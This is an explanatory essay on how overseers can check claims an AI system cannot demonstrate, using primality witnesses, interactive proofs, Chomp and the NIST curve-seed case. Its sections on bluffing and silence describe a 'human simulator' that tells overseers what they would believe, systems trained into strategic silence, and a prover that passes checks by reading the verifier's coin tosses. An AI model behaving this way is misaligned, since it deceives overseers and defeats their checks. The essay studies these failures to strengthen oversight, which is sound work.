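# Knowledge that an AI system holds but cannot demonstrate, and how overseers should treat it

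## What it means to know something and be unable to show it

An AI system can state something true without being able to demonstrate it. It may have no example to give, or have one that it must keep secret. It may say that an argument is wrong but be unable to locate the error. Its overseers then have to decide whether to believe the claim, try to test it another way, or set it aside. Computer scientists have worked on versions of this problem since the 1980s, mostly in cryptography and the theory of proofs. AI safety researchers took it up in the 2020s because they expected models to know things that their overseers could not check directly.

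Testing whether 91 is prime illustrates much of the difficulty. A theorem of Fermat's says that if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. So if 91 were prime, 2^90 would leave remainder 1. It leaves 64 instead. Since 2^12 is 4,096, which is 45 × 91 + 1, it leaves remainder 1. So 2^84, which is (2^12)^7, also leaves 1, and 2^90 leaves the same remainder as 2^6, which is 64. This proves that 91 is composite without identifying a factor.

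With base 3, the same test doesn't show that 91 is composite. Since 3^6 is 729, or 8 × 91 + 1, and 90 is a multiple of 6, 3^90 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 91, as it would if 91 were prime.

Now suppose an AI system reports that 91 is composite. Four things might hold, and they can come apart.

- The claim is true. This needs no merit in the system. One that answered "composite" to everything would be right about 91. It would also be right more than 99% of the time on random numbers near 2^250, where only about one in 173 is prime.
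- The system has good grounds. It ran the base-2 test, say, or it ran the test last week and kept only the verdict.
- The system holds a witness, meaning an object that lets anyone check the claim quickly. The factor 7 is one. A system that kept only last week's verdict has grounds and no witness.
- The system can convince a particular verifier. A child who knows long division but has never heard of Fermat will accept 7 × 13 at once and get nothing from the number 64.

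The last of these can also hold without the first. Someone who accepts as prime any number that passes the Fermat test for a single base will believe that 91 is prime if the system shows them the result for base 3.

### The remainder as a witness

The remainder 64 is a witness, though not a factor. *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980) calls a base that shows n is composite "a witness to the compositeness of n", and anyone can repeat the calculation. Base 2 fully supports the claim "91 is composite" but gives no support to the claim "7 divides 91". So whether a claim is unwitnessed (made without exhibiting a witness) depends on its exact wording and on what the verifier can check. The distinction hardly matters for 91, since anyone can find the factor 7. For a 600-digit number, a computer can still run the test in a moment, but finding the factors may be impossible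 in practice.

Rabin's test adds a condition to Fermat's. When n − 1 is even, it also raises the base to the power (n − 1)/2, and counts the base as a witness if the remainder on division by n, less 1, shares a proper factor with n. For example, base 3 passes Fermat's test for n = 91, but 3^45 leaves a remainder of 27 on division by 91. Since 27 − 1 = 26 shares the factor 13 with 91, base 3 is a witness under Rabin's test and also reveals a factor. Of the 90 possible bases, 54 show that 91 is composite under Fermat's condition and 72 under Rabin's.

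Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the bases are witnesses. Fermat's condition gives no such guarantee. It fails to show that a Carmichael number is composite unless the base shares a factor with the number. For the Carmichael number 652,969,351, which is 271 × 811 × 2,971, 75.13% of the bases are still witnesses under Rabin's condition.

A verdict that a number is prime, by contrast, is not a proof. The test declares a number prime if it tries k random bases and finds no witness, and the chance that it does so for a composite number is below 1 in 4^k. With 50 bases, that is less than 1 in 2^100. Rabin thought it nonsensical to call the number "prime with probability 1 − 1/2^100", since a number is either prime or not. One can say instead that the verdict came from a procedure that almost never errs.

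He used the test to assert that 2^400 − 593 is the largest prime below 2^400. Half of that assertion has witnesses: every number in between is composite, and for each of them there is something to show. The other half, that 2^400 − 593 is prime, rests on the reliability of the test. (Other methods can produce a certificate that a number is prime. This one does not.)

### Provers, verifiers and oracles

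*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) is the source of the standard vocabulary for such situations. The prover makes a claim and may have unlimited computing power. The verifier checks the claim with limited time and a supply of random coin tosses. A good checking procedure has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with very high probability. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover does.

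The number 91 shows how soundness can fail and how to repair it. Suppose a prover falsely claims that 91 is prime, and the verifier asks for one base that passes Fermat's test. The prover can always offer 3, which passes, so the verifier accepts the false claim every time. If the verifier instead picks the base at random, the prover succeeds with probability 36/90, or 40%. Over ten independent picks, that chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 10 million with Rabin's condition. The verifier could do all the work alone in this toy case, but such procedures are more useful when it can't.

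The two versions differ in who chose the question. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses, and does not have to trust the prover or know its program. This is a large part of the appeal for overseers of AI systems, since they often have little idea how a model reached its answer.

Completeness is easier to misread. It guarantees that a prover able to follow the procedure will succeed with a true claim, but it doesn't cover a system that is right and bad at following procedures. A failed check therefore counts against the claim only to the extent that the system would have passed if the claim were true. With current models, overseers should measure how likely that is beforehand.

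A successful proof can reveal more than it needs to. The obvious way to prove that a network contains a closed route through every point exactly once is to show the route, but then the verifier learns the route too. When the obvious proof would reveal a password or a dangerous recipe, the overseer needs a check that does not disclose it.

Many claims are not about numbers or networks, and calculation cannot settle them. To check these, the verifier needs an oracle, a source of answers that it can query but not look into, such as a laboratory test, a panel of human judges or the web. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the discovery of Neptune as an example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but they could not demonstrate it until Johann Galle observed the planet through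 a telescope in 1846. Extra observations do not always help, though. In another of their examples, a drone streams its laser-scanner readings to a human operator who cannot interpret them. The drone's guesses about the shapes around it may be far better than the operator's, even though both have the same data.

### Two meanings of "the system knows"

There is no generally accepted philosophical theory of knowledge to apply to AI systems, as Friedl and colleagues note. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its world. Two working definitions cover much of what an overseer needs.

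The first is reliability. The system knows the answer if it is reliably right on questions of this kind. Rabin's "prime" verdicts count as knowledge only in this sense. The difficulty is deciding which questions are of the same kind. A system that always says "composite" scores above 99% on random large numbers but knows nothing about any of them, and it would score only 50% on a set that was half primes. A worse problem is that an overseer can measure reliability only on questions that someone can eventually settle, and the interesting questions may not resemble those.

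Under the second meaning, a system knows something if one can compute it from the system. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) developed this idea for cryptography. A prover knows a witness if an efficient algorithm that can query the prover as an oracle can produce that witness (the full definition also covers provers that convince a verifier only some of the time). Without the efficiency requirement, every system would know the factors of 91, because the algorithm could ignore the system and divide by 7. Getting the information must take much less computation with the system than without it.

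How much a model knows can depend on which of the two meanings is used. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open-weight language models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, paired right answers with wrong ones, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a given score ranked the right answer higher. Some scores used only the models' output probabilities, while another came from a simple linear classifier applied to the models' internal states. Measured knowledge was higher with the classifier's score than with the output-based scores for all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

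In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. The model knew these answers if knowledge is judged by what one can compute from the model, but not if it is judged by the answers the model gives. The classifier could hardly have learned who married whom from anywhere except the model, because its training data did not include the facts in the test.

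Latent knowledge is information that a model's internal states carry but its answers do not report. The term owes much to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. In their example, a burglar tampers with the camera, and the AI then correctly predicts a normal-looking picture. They argue that it could hardly do so without in some sense knowing about the tampering.

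They had no formal definition of that sense. A LessWrong post, *core assumptions of elk*, quotes their working criteria. These include that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and that this tracking helps the model do its task better. This seems a sensible refinement of the second meaning, since it rules out information that merely happens to be recoverable. The post also points out that the criteria assume the model has something like our concept of a diamond. If the model instead predicts everything atom by atom, it is much less clear what there is to extract.

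Different methods test different meanings of "knowing." Comparing a system's stated confidence with how its claims turn out tests reliability. Proofs of knowledge, which are protocols showing that a prover holds a witness, and audits of a model's internal states both test whether someone could compute the information from the system. Interactive questioning and debates in which a second system looks for errors mostly test the claim itself, rather than either kind of knowledge. That may be enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether 91 is composite.

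### Bluffing and silence

If a system's training rewards it for claims that are accepted, any fixed rule about unwitnessed claims also shapes the system. In an invented example, a system faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions and cannot produce a witness for any of its answers. It has good grounds for its answers to 100 of the questions and would get 95 of them right. It can only guess on the other 900 and would be right half the time.

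If the overseer accepts every claim, the system does best by answering every question confidently, even when it is guessing. The overseer then gets 1,000 answers, 455 of them false, and has no way to tell the guesses from the rest.

If the overseer rejects every claim without a witness, no false claim gets through, but the 95 true answers are lost as well. A system that is never rewarded for such claims also has no reason to make them, and if training penalises unsupported claims, it will favour versions that stay quiet. From outside, such a system looks the same as one that has nothing to report. The 9% of questions in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues give a rough idea of how much knowledge can be missed when only stated answers count, even though nobody had trained those models to keep quiet.

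A system can also get its claims accepted by saying whatever the overseer would believe anyway. Christiano and colleagues call a model that answers like this a human simulator. Its answers look perfect wherever the overseer can check them, and they go wrong in exactly the cases where the overseer needed help. More careful feedback does not reliably remove the problem. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that usually work, or that look inside the model.

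An overseer has to treat claims the system cannot demonstrate case by case, or at least type by type. The overseer first finds out why the system can't show its evidence, because a claim based on secret evidence needs a different check from a hunch, and then chooses a check that doesn't require that evidence. If the system will keep making such claims, the overseer also has to decide how to score and reward them, and then audit what the system leaves unsaid. Finally, the overseer decides whether to act on the claim, based on the result of the check and how much harm a mistake would do.

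## Finding out why a claim comes without a witness

An overseer can begin by asking the system why it can't demonstrate what it claims to know, but the answer is another claim. A system with no evidence can say "I can't reveal it" as easily as one that holds a real secret. It is safer to sort the claim by what the overseer can establish independently. The overseer can do most of this sorting with four questions.

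1. What exactly is the claim? "The first player can win this game" and "this opening move wins" need different evidence.
2. Could any object settle it? If the claim is that something does not exist, there is usually no object to show. A few claims are almost certainly true and have no proof at all.
3. If an object could settle it, does the system hold one? If so, either the object has to stay secret or checking it costs too much.
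4. If the system holds no such object, what does it have instead? It may have a proof that the object exists, or only a belief that it absorbed from its training data or reached without writing down any steps.

If the answers remain unclear, the overseer should treat the claim as a bare belief. Overseers usually check a bare belief against the system's track record, which doesn't depend on the system's account of itself.

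### A proof that gives no example

In Chomp, two players take turns eating a rectangular bar of chocolate. A player picks a square and eats it, along with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisonous, and whoever eats it loses. The first player can force a win on every bar larger than a single square.

To prove that the first player has a winning opening move, suppose they eat only the bottom-right corner. Either that move wins, or the opponent has a winning reply. Any reply would have removed the corner anyway, so the first player could have opened with the winning reply and left the same position. Game theorists call this a strategy-stealing argument.

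Both cases occur. Eating the corner wins on a 2 × 3 bar but loses on a 3 × 3 bar, where the opponent can reply at the centre. That reply leaves an L with two equal arms, and the opponent then copies each of the first player's moves on the opposite arm. The first player could have won by opening at the centre.

This is a non-constructive proof, meaning it shows that something exists without producing an example. Finding the example can be much harder. *Combinatorial Game Complexity* (2015) calls the question of who wins at Chomp trivial, but notes that nobody knows a fast way to find the winning move. A bar of 10 rows and 42 columns has about 16 billion possible positions. For that bar, *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) gives exactly three winning openings: row 5, column 36; row 7, column 30; and row 8, column 26.

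In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) studied a wider class of games that includes Chomp and has the same kind of proof. They showed that finding a winning move in these games is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. They did not show this for rectangular Chomp, so someone may still find a fast method for it.

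In this case, the proof is better evidence than the move. An overseer who hears that row 5, column 36 wins has no quick way to check it. Bodwin and Grossman point out that such games have, in general, no short certificate that a move is the right one. The strategy-stealing proof takes a minute to read. If a proof is too long to read, a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step mechanically, can check a formal version. The overseer then needs to read only the formal statement, to make sure it matches what the system claimed.

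### An example that is expensive to check

Suppose every two of 60 points are joined by a link, and a coin toss decides whether each of the 1,770 links is red or blue. A system examines the result and claims that no group of 10 points has all the links among them in one colour.

A group of 10 has 45 links, so the chance that they are all the same colour is 2 × 2^−45, or 2^−44. There are C(60,10) = 75,394,027,566 groups. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of single-coloured groups, about 0.004. The chance of at least one can't exceed the expected number, so the claim holds for more than 99.5% of colourings.

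The overseer can see the example here, but looking at it doesn't settle the claim. A direct check would go through some 75 billion groups, so the overseer should first look for a faster one. In this case, a program can build up the groups one point at a time and drop a group as soon as a second colour appears in it. A random colouring of this size has only about 40,000 single-coloured groups of two to nine points, so an ordinary computer can finish almost at once. With 1,000 points, though, the same method would have to work through more than 500 billion groups.

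If no practical check exists, the overseer can rely on the probability, but only if the coin tosses were fair. A system that picks the colouring itself could plant a single-coloured group of 10, and the 99.5% figure would no longer apply. The overseer should therefore toss the coins, just as the verifier in the Fermat test should pick the base. If the claim is false, anyone who finds the 10 offending points can show them to the overseer, who can confirm the error by inspecting the 45 links between them.

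### A witness that nobody has found

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 512 bits for the widely used SHA-512. Two different inputs with the same output are called a collision. SHA-512 must have collisions, because there are 2^513 inputs of 513 bits and only 2^512 possible outputs. As with Chomp, the proof gives no example, and nobody has found one. Unlike a Chomp move, a collision would be an excellent witness, since anyone could hash the two inputs and compare the outputs.

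*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) observes that if a hash function has a collision, a short, fast program that prints it also exists. Calling the function "collision-resistant" therefore has to mean that nobody knows such a program, rather than that none exists. This is not a mathematical property of the function, because it depends on what people know. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* says of SHA-512 that "no human being knows the algorithm, at least so far as we know".

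Rogaway solved this by changing the form of the theorems. The traditional form is "if an attack on this protocol exists, then a program that finds collisions exists". For a fixed hash function, this is trivially true because such a program always exists. He instead proves that "if you know an attack, you know a way to find collisions", and gives the procedure for turning the attack into a collision-finding program.

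Digital signatures show how the conversion works. In many systems, the owner of a key signs a message's hash rather than the message itself. An attacker who has seen some signed messages might then forge a signature on a new one. If the new message has the same hash as one the owner signed, the attacker has produced a collision. If it doesn't, the attacker has forged a signature on a fresh hash, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. So if nobody can produce a collision or break the underlying scheme, nobody can forge signatures in the combined system.

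The strongest version of this approach only requires being able to run the attacker, not understand it. Rogaway mentions a tamper-resistant device, a big program and a human brain as possible attackers. An AI model that nobody can interpret would also qualify.

When a system says that a protocol is secure, an overseer can therefore ask for a conversion that anyone can check. The system can't show that no attack exists, but it may be able to supply the conversion. The overseer must still assume that nobody can find a collision, and the evidence for that is a history of failed attempts, which a later success can overturn. When Rogaway was writing, researchers had recently mounted successful attacks on a family of older hash functions, including MD5 and SHA-1.

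AI systems now do some of the searching for attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Researchers found both using Claude Mythos Preview, and neither affected systems in use. A claim that nobody knows of an attack should therefore include a date, and preferably a list of the models used to search for one.

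### A claim that something does not exist

Suppose a system claims that the centre is the only winning opening on a 3 × 3 Chomp bar. It can show that the centre wins, but that leaves open whether some other opening wins too. There is no object called "the absence of a second winning move". On a small bar, a list of refutations does the job:

- Three openings, the bottom-right corner and the two squares next to it, lose to a reply at the centre.
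- Two openings leave a rectangle of six squares, where the opponent wins by eating the corner opposite the poison.
- Two openings leave a single line of three squares, and the opponent eats all of it except the poison.
- The last opening is the poisonous square itself.

That covers all eight alternatives. A similar list for the 10 × 42 bar would be enormous. Three winning moves would support the claim "at least three", but "exactly three" is also a claim about every other square on the bar.

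If the claim covers infinitely many cases, a list of checked cases cannot establish it, so it needs a general proof. Sheiner (2026), in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp*, proved that every bar with three rows has exactly one winning opening, which settled part of a question from 1974. The proof sorts bars by their number of columns. For 1, 3, 4, 6 or 8 columns, for example, the winning move is in the second row, and for 2, 5, 7, 9 or 12 it is in the third. Strategy-stealing shows that every number of columns belongs to at least one of these two sequences, and the new, harder part of the proof shows that none belongs to both. Sheiner used AI tools for exploration and drafting, but this hardly affects whether a reader should believe the theorem, because the proof assistant Lean 4 has verified a complete formal version.

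Some claims of absence have neither a list nor a known proof. For a few, such as the claim that no relabelling turns one network into another, the overseer can ask random questions that the prover would probably fail if the claim were false. For most practical claims, such as "this program has no security holes", the best substitute is a documented search. Its value depends on how likely it was to find a hole if one existed, which an overseer can estimate by planting faults beforehand. If the search catches only 8 of 20 planted faults, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

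### A claim that is almost certainly true and has no proof

If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results as a string of bits, you can claim with more than 99.9% confidence that no program shorter than 999,990 bits prints that string. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2^999,990 programs that short. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

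However, there is no proof, for any particular million-bit string, that no program shorter than 999,990 bits prints it. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in the 1970s. Suppose that a set of axioms and rules proves no falsehoods, that a reasonably short program can check its proofs, and that it could prove this about some million-bit string. Then one could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves this about any string, and prints that string. The program would need to contain the rules, the number 999,990 and a few more instructions, which for the usual axioms of mathematics come to far less than 999,990 bits. It would then print a string that the rules had proved no program that short can print. Since the rules prove no falsehoods, no such proof can exist.

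Mathematicians can therefore prove that more than 99.9% of million-bit strings have the property, but they can't prove that any particular string does. (Proofs may be possible for short enough strings, with the cut-off depending on the axioms.) The colouring of 60 points rests on a similar counting argument, but more computing power would settle that case. It would not help with the strings, because some of the shorter programs run for ever and no general method identifies all of them.

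An overseer who demands a proof of such a claim will reject it, although it is almost certainly true. The counting argument is good evidence if the overseer tossed the coins, but it gives no support if the system supplied the string. For example, the first million binary digits of π look random, but a very short program prints them. That program would be a witness for the opposite claim, that the string can be shortened.

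### A witness that has to stay secret

Sometimes the system has the witness but has a good reason not to show it. The witness might be a password, a private key, or the exact input that crashes a hospital's software. The overseer can then ask the system to do something that would be hard to do without the secret.

Suppose the secret is the factors of 91, and that 91 is too large for anyone else to factor. The overseer picks a number at random, say 10, and asks for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 10 on division by 91. A system that knows the factors 7 and 13 can multiply 6 by 12 to get 72, then find a number that, multiplied by 5, gives 1 more than a multiple of 72. One such number is 29, since 5 × 29 is 145, so raising a number to the 29th power undoes raising it to the fifth. The system calculates that 10^29 leaves a remainder of 82 and answers "82". The overseer confirms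 that 82^5 leaves 10, without seeing 7 or 13.

For suitably chosen 600-digit numbers, nobody knows a practical way to answer such questions without the factors. The answers show directly that the system can take fifth roots, but only indirectly that it holds the factors. The overseer also learns a fifth root of 10, which is more than whether the claim is true. Zero-knowledge protocols avoid revealing this extra information, and Google has used one to vouch for a circuit it did not want to publish. If a system says it must keep its evidence secret but can't pass any check of this sort, its appeal to secrecy gives the overseer no additional reason to believe it.

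### A belief with no recorded grounds

A system might look at a photograph of a country road with no signs or landmarks and say that it shows northern Portugal. If the overseer asks for reasons, the system may mention the soil and the road markings, but these may not have produced the answer. Much of what language models know is like this, including the facts about spouses and manufacturers that Gekhman and colleagues tested. Models can also work something out internally without writing down the steps.

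The overseer should first try to get evidence for the belief that can be checked. The system might find the same road in a public collection of street images, for instance. Evidence found afterwards counts in full, even if it played no part in the original answer.

If the system finds nothing, the overseer can only judge the claim by the system's track record. Suppose it has judged 200 photographs whose locations the overseer knows, and got 180 right. Its reliability on photographs like these is then probably between 85% and 93%. This estimate applies to the new photograph only if it resembles the other 200.

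### The elliptic-curve seeds, a case that changed category

In October 2026, an AI system found a witness that people had spent years looking for. The case concerned the elliptic curves that protect many internet connections, which have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that nearly every value of b should be secure as far as anyone knows, but that someone could in principle engineer a value that weakens the encryption.

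The US standards institute NIST adopted the curves in 2000. To prevent anyone from choosing b by hand, the standard derives it by hashing a seed, a published string of 160 bits. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain them. The NSA could have tried a vast number of seeds and kept one that led to a weak curve. Cook notes that this suspicion had some basis, since the NSA put a backdoor into a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

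Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had produced the seeds, said in 2014 that he had made them by hashing a joke in English, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but no longer remembered the wording. If he was right, the original sentence was a witness, but nobody knew the exact wording. In 2023, after Solinas had died, Valsorda offered a reward for it in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

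The search for a sentence failed because none existed. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, reports that an internal Claude model guessed that the NSA's software had used an ordinary random number generator from a 1990s programming library. Some related seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block, a pattern that fitted one such generator and would occur by chance once in 5,810 times. The generator can run backwards as easily as forwards, so the model could recover its starting values, which were clock readings, in seconds, from between May 1997 and April 1998.

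Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote a separate program to verify the result. For the curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed is the 1,842nd 20-byte block that the generator produced. This match cannot be a coincidence, because a random 160-bit string would have only about a 1 in 2^121 chance of being among the strings searched. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and 8,000 blocks for each second would make about 2^39 strings.

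The clock reading and the block number are a full witness, because anyone can run the generator and compare its output with the published seed without trusting Claude or knowing how it guessed right. The case also shows that a sincere explanation can be unreliable, since Solinas apparently misremembered his own method.

However, the finding is a witness only for the claim that the seeds came from a generator started by the clock. The claim that the curves have no backdoor still has no witness, because it is a claim that something does not exist. The finding does limit how much choice the NSA could have had. Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and then any of the first 16 suitable blocks, which gives about a billion (2^30) options. This rules out a method for planting a weak curve that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described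 in 2017, which relied on 2^70 options, about a trillion times as many.

It doesn't rule out every backdoor. With a billion options, the NSA could still have expected to find a curve with a weakness that affects at least one curve in a billion. But public researchers would have had to miss a weakness that common for more than 25 years, which Valsorda, citing earlier work by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, considers implausible.

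Part of the procedure is still unknown. About half of the suitable seeds in these runs never became published curves, and nobody knows why. For P-256, the 876th block would also have worked, though choosing between two candidates gives far too little freedom to steer towards a rare weakness. Owen adds that the origin of most of the curves' base points, another published parameter, is also unexplained.

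Cook concludes that the researchers showed the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. According to Owen, Anthropic concluded that the finding makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, and that seems right.

### What can stand in for the witness

| Why there is no witness | Example | What can stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| The proof gives no example | The first player can win at Chomp | The proof, which a person or a proof assistant can check |
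| The example is expensive to check | A random colouring of the links among 60 points | A cheaper check or, failing that, a probability bound with coins that the overseer tosses |
| Nobody has found the witness | A collision in SHA-512; until October 2026, the origin of the curve seeds | A proof that the witness exists; for security claims, a conversion from any attack into a collision, plus a dated record of failed attempts |
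| The claim is that something does not exist | No second winning opening in three-row Chomp | A refutation of every alternative, a general proof, random questioning, or a search with a known detection rate |
| The claim is almost certainly true and has no proof | Nobody can shorten a particular random million-bit string by more than 10 bits | A counting argument, with coins that the overseer tosses |
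| The witness has to stay secret | The factors of a large number | Correct answers to random questions that require the secret |
| The belief has no recorded grounds | The location of a photograph without landmarks | Evidence that the system finds afterwards, or its track record on similar questions |

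## Questioning a system until a false claim would be caught

Some true claims have no proof short enough for an overseer to read in a lifetime. The overseer can sometimes test them with an interactive proof, a series of partly random questions that an honest system can answer and a bluffing one would probably fail. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary written proof to a book, which a reader can check but cannot question. An interactive proof allows questions but carries a small chance of error.

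### Telling two networks apart

Two networks have six points each. In the first, the links form a hexagon, 1–2–3–4–5–6–1. In the second, they form two separate triangles, 1–2–3–1 and 4–5–6–4. A prover claims that no renumbering of the points turns one network into the other. This is obvious with six points, but it may be hard to see with thousands. The verifier can then test the claim as follows.

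1. It tosses a coin in secret to pick one of the two networks.
2. It renumbers the points of that network at random and sends the prover the new list of links.
3. It asks the prover which network the list came from.

Suppose the list is 1–4, 1–6, 4–6, 2–3, 2–5, 3–5. Points 1, 4 and 6 are all linked to each other, so the prover answers "the second". A prover that can tell the networks apart always answers correctly.

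Now suppose the claim is false because the second network is also a hexagon, 1–3–5–2–4–6–1. Six numbered points can form 60 different hexagons, and a random renumbering produces each of them equally often, whichever network the verifier started from. The list therefore contains no information about the coin. Even a prover with unlimited computing power guesses the coin flip correctly only half the time, and it passes all 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, about one in a million.

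The verifier must keep its coin tosses secret from the prover. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, distinguishes such private-coin proofs from public-coin ones, in which the prover may see each toss. An AI system that could read the verifier's memory or predict its random number generator would pass every round without knowing anything about the networks. The generator behind the elliptic-curve seeds, which a Claude model reconstructed from clock readings, would therefore be a poor choice.

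### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check the total of a very long sum without adding it up. For a small example, let g(x, y) = 3x + 2xy, and keep only remainders on division by 17. The prover claims that the four values of g with x and y equal to 0 or 1 add up to 8. They are 0, 0, 3 and 5, so the claim is true. The protocol reaches the same verdict like this:

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result as a formula in x. Since g(x, 0) is 3x and g(x, 1) is 5x, the formula is 8x.
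2. The verifier checks that the formula gives the claimed total: 8 × 0 + 8 × 1 = 8. It then picks a random number from 0 to 16, say 5, and sends it to the prover. The formula gives 40, which leaves 6, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 6.
3. The prover sends g(5, y) as a formula in y, which is 15 + 10y.
4. The verifier adds the values at 0 and 1, which are 15 and 25. They make 40, which leaves 6, as required. It picks a second random number, say 3, and the formula gives 45, which leaves 11.
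5. The verifier works out g(5, 3) for itself. It is 15 + 30 = 45, which also leaves 11, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 9. It can't send 8x, because that would fail the first check, so it sends 9x. The challenge 5 gives 45, which leaves 11, but the true value is 6. The prover now has to defend 11, so it sends 15 + 15y, which passes the next check because 15 + 30 = 45 leaves 11. The challenge 3 then gives 60, which leaves 9. The verifier rejects because g(5, 3) leaves 11.

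The liar could have escaped only by luck. A false total forces it to send a wrong formula, whose straight line agrees with the correct one on at most one of the 17 possible challenges. Its chance of escaping is therefore at most 1 in 17 at each of the two challenges, and at most 2 in 17, or about 12%, overall.

In general, if the formula has n variables, none raised to a power above d, and the arithmetic uses remainders modulo a prime p, a false claim goes undetected with probability at most nd/p. With 60 variables, the sum has about 10^18 terms, but the verifier needs only 60 rounds and a single value of g. If d is 1 and p is 2^61 − 1, the probability of missing a false claim is less than 1 in 10^16. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the protocol's guarantees, with the proof checked by the proof assistant Isabelle.

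The protocol is useful well beyond arithmetic, because logic translates into sums. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes xy. Adding up the translated formula over all settings of its variables counts the settings that make it true. The claim that no setting makes it true is then the claim that the total is 0. This gives the overseer a way to check some claims of absence without a list of refutations. (The prime has to be larger than the number of settings, or a large total could leave a remainder of 0.)

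### What IP = PSPACE says

In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that the complexity classes IP and PSPACE are the same. IP contains the yes-or-no problems that have interactive proofs, in which an efficient verifier can check a "yes" by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory.

Written proofs short enough to check probably cover far fewer claims than questioning does. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) point out in *iSMC* that even for the claim that no setting of a formula's variables makes it true, any system of written certificates needs exponentially long ones in the worst case, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. In Chomp, an overseer has no quick way to confirm alone that row 5, column 36 wins on the 10 × 42 bar, but could check this by questioning the system, because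 the claim has an interactive proof.

The theorem guarantees that some honest prover can convince the verifier, but it puts no practical limit on how much computation that prover needs. In the textbook protocol for a game, the prover's sums range over every possible line of play. Finding out only who wins takes far less computation, because each of the bar's 16 billion positions can be evaluated just once.

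For some problems, better protocols have closed most of this gap. Czerner and colleagues built a model checker, a program that decides whether a system such as a circuit can ever get into a forbidden state. After solving a problem, it proves its answer interactively, using a protocol related to sum-check that works with remainders modulo 2^61 − 1. Proving took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as solving. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, on problems that could take the prover up to 15 minutes, and the chance of missing an error was at most about 1 in 4 million. But the solver has to work in a way that suits the protocol, which made it on average almost six times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker.

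That overhead is modest for a user who doesn't trust the machine that did the work. But the program has a record of every step of its computation. An AI system may have reached its answer without leaving such a record, and then the overseer needs to know whether being able to answer correctly is enough to let the system prove its answers.

### The gap between deciding and proving

For many problems, questioning the system is enough to catch a false claim. Suppose a system can only say whether a logical formula has a solution. Given "(x or y) and not x", it says yes. The overseer sets x to true and asks again, and the system says no, so x must be false. The overseer then sets y to true as well, and the system says yes. With two extra questions, the overseer has obtained the solution "x false, y true", which anyone can check. The same method works for every NP-complete problem, meaning the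 hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check.

In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) call a prover competitive if it needs only the ability to decide the question, plus a moderate amount of ordinary computation. They asked whether every problem in NP, the class of problems with checkable solutions, has a competitive prover, and found that some probably do not.

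A claim can have several kinds of witness, as "91 is composite" does, and some may be much easier to find than others. Bellare and Goldwasser therefore count a problem as hard to prove only if every possible kind of witness is harder to find than the answer. They show that NP contains such a problem if a certain assumption holds.

The assumption is that, for some problems, a computer can check a solution in double-exponential time but can't find one in that time. Double-exponential time means a number of steps such as 2^(2^n) for an input of n bits. Nobody had proved this assumption when the paper was written. It is similar to the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, but concerns much longer running times. The theorem's conclusion would itself imply that P ≠ NP.

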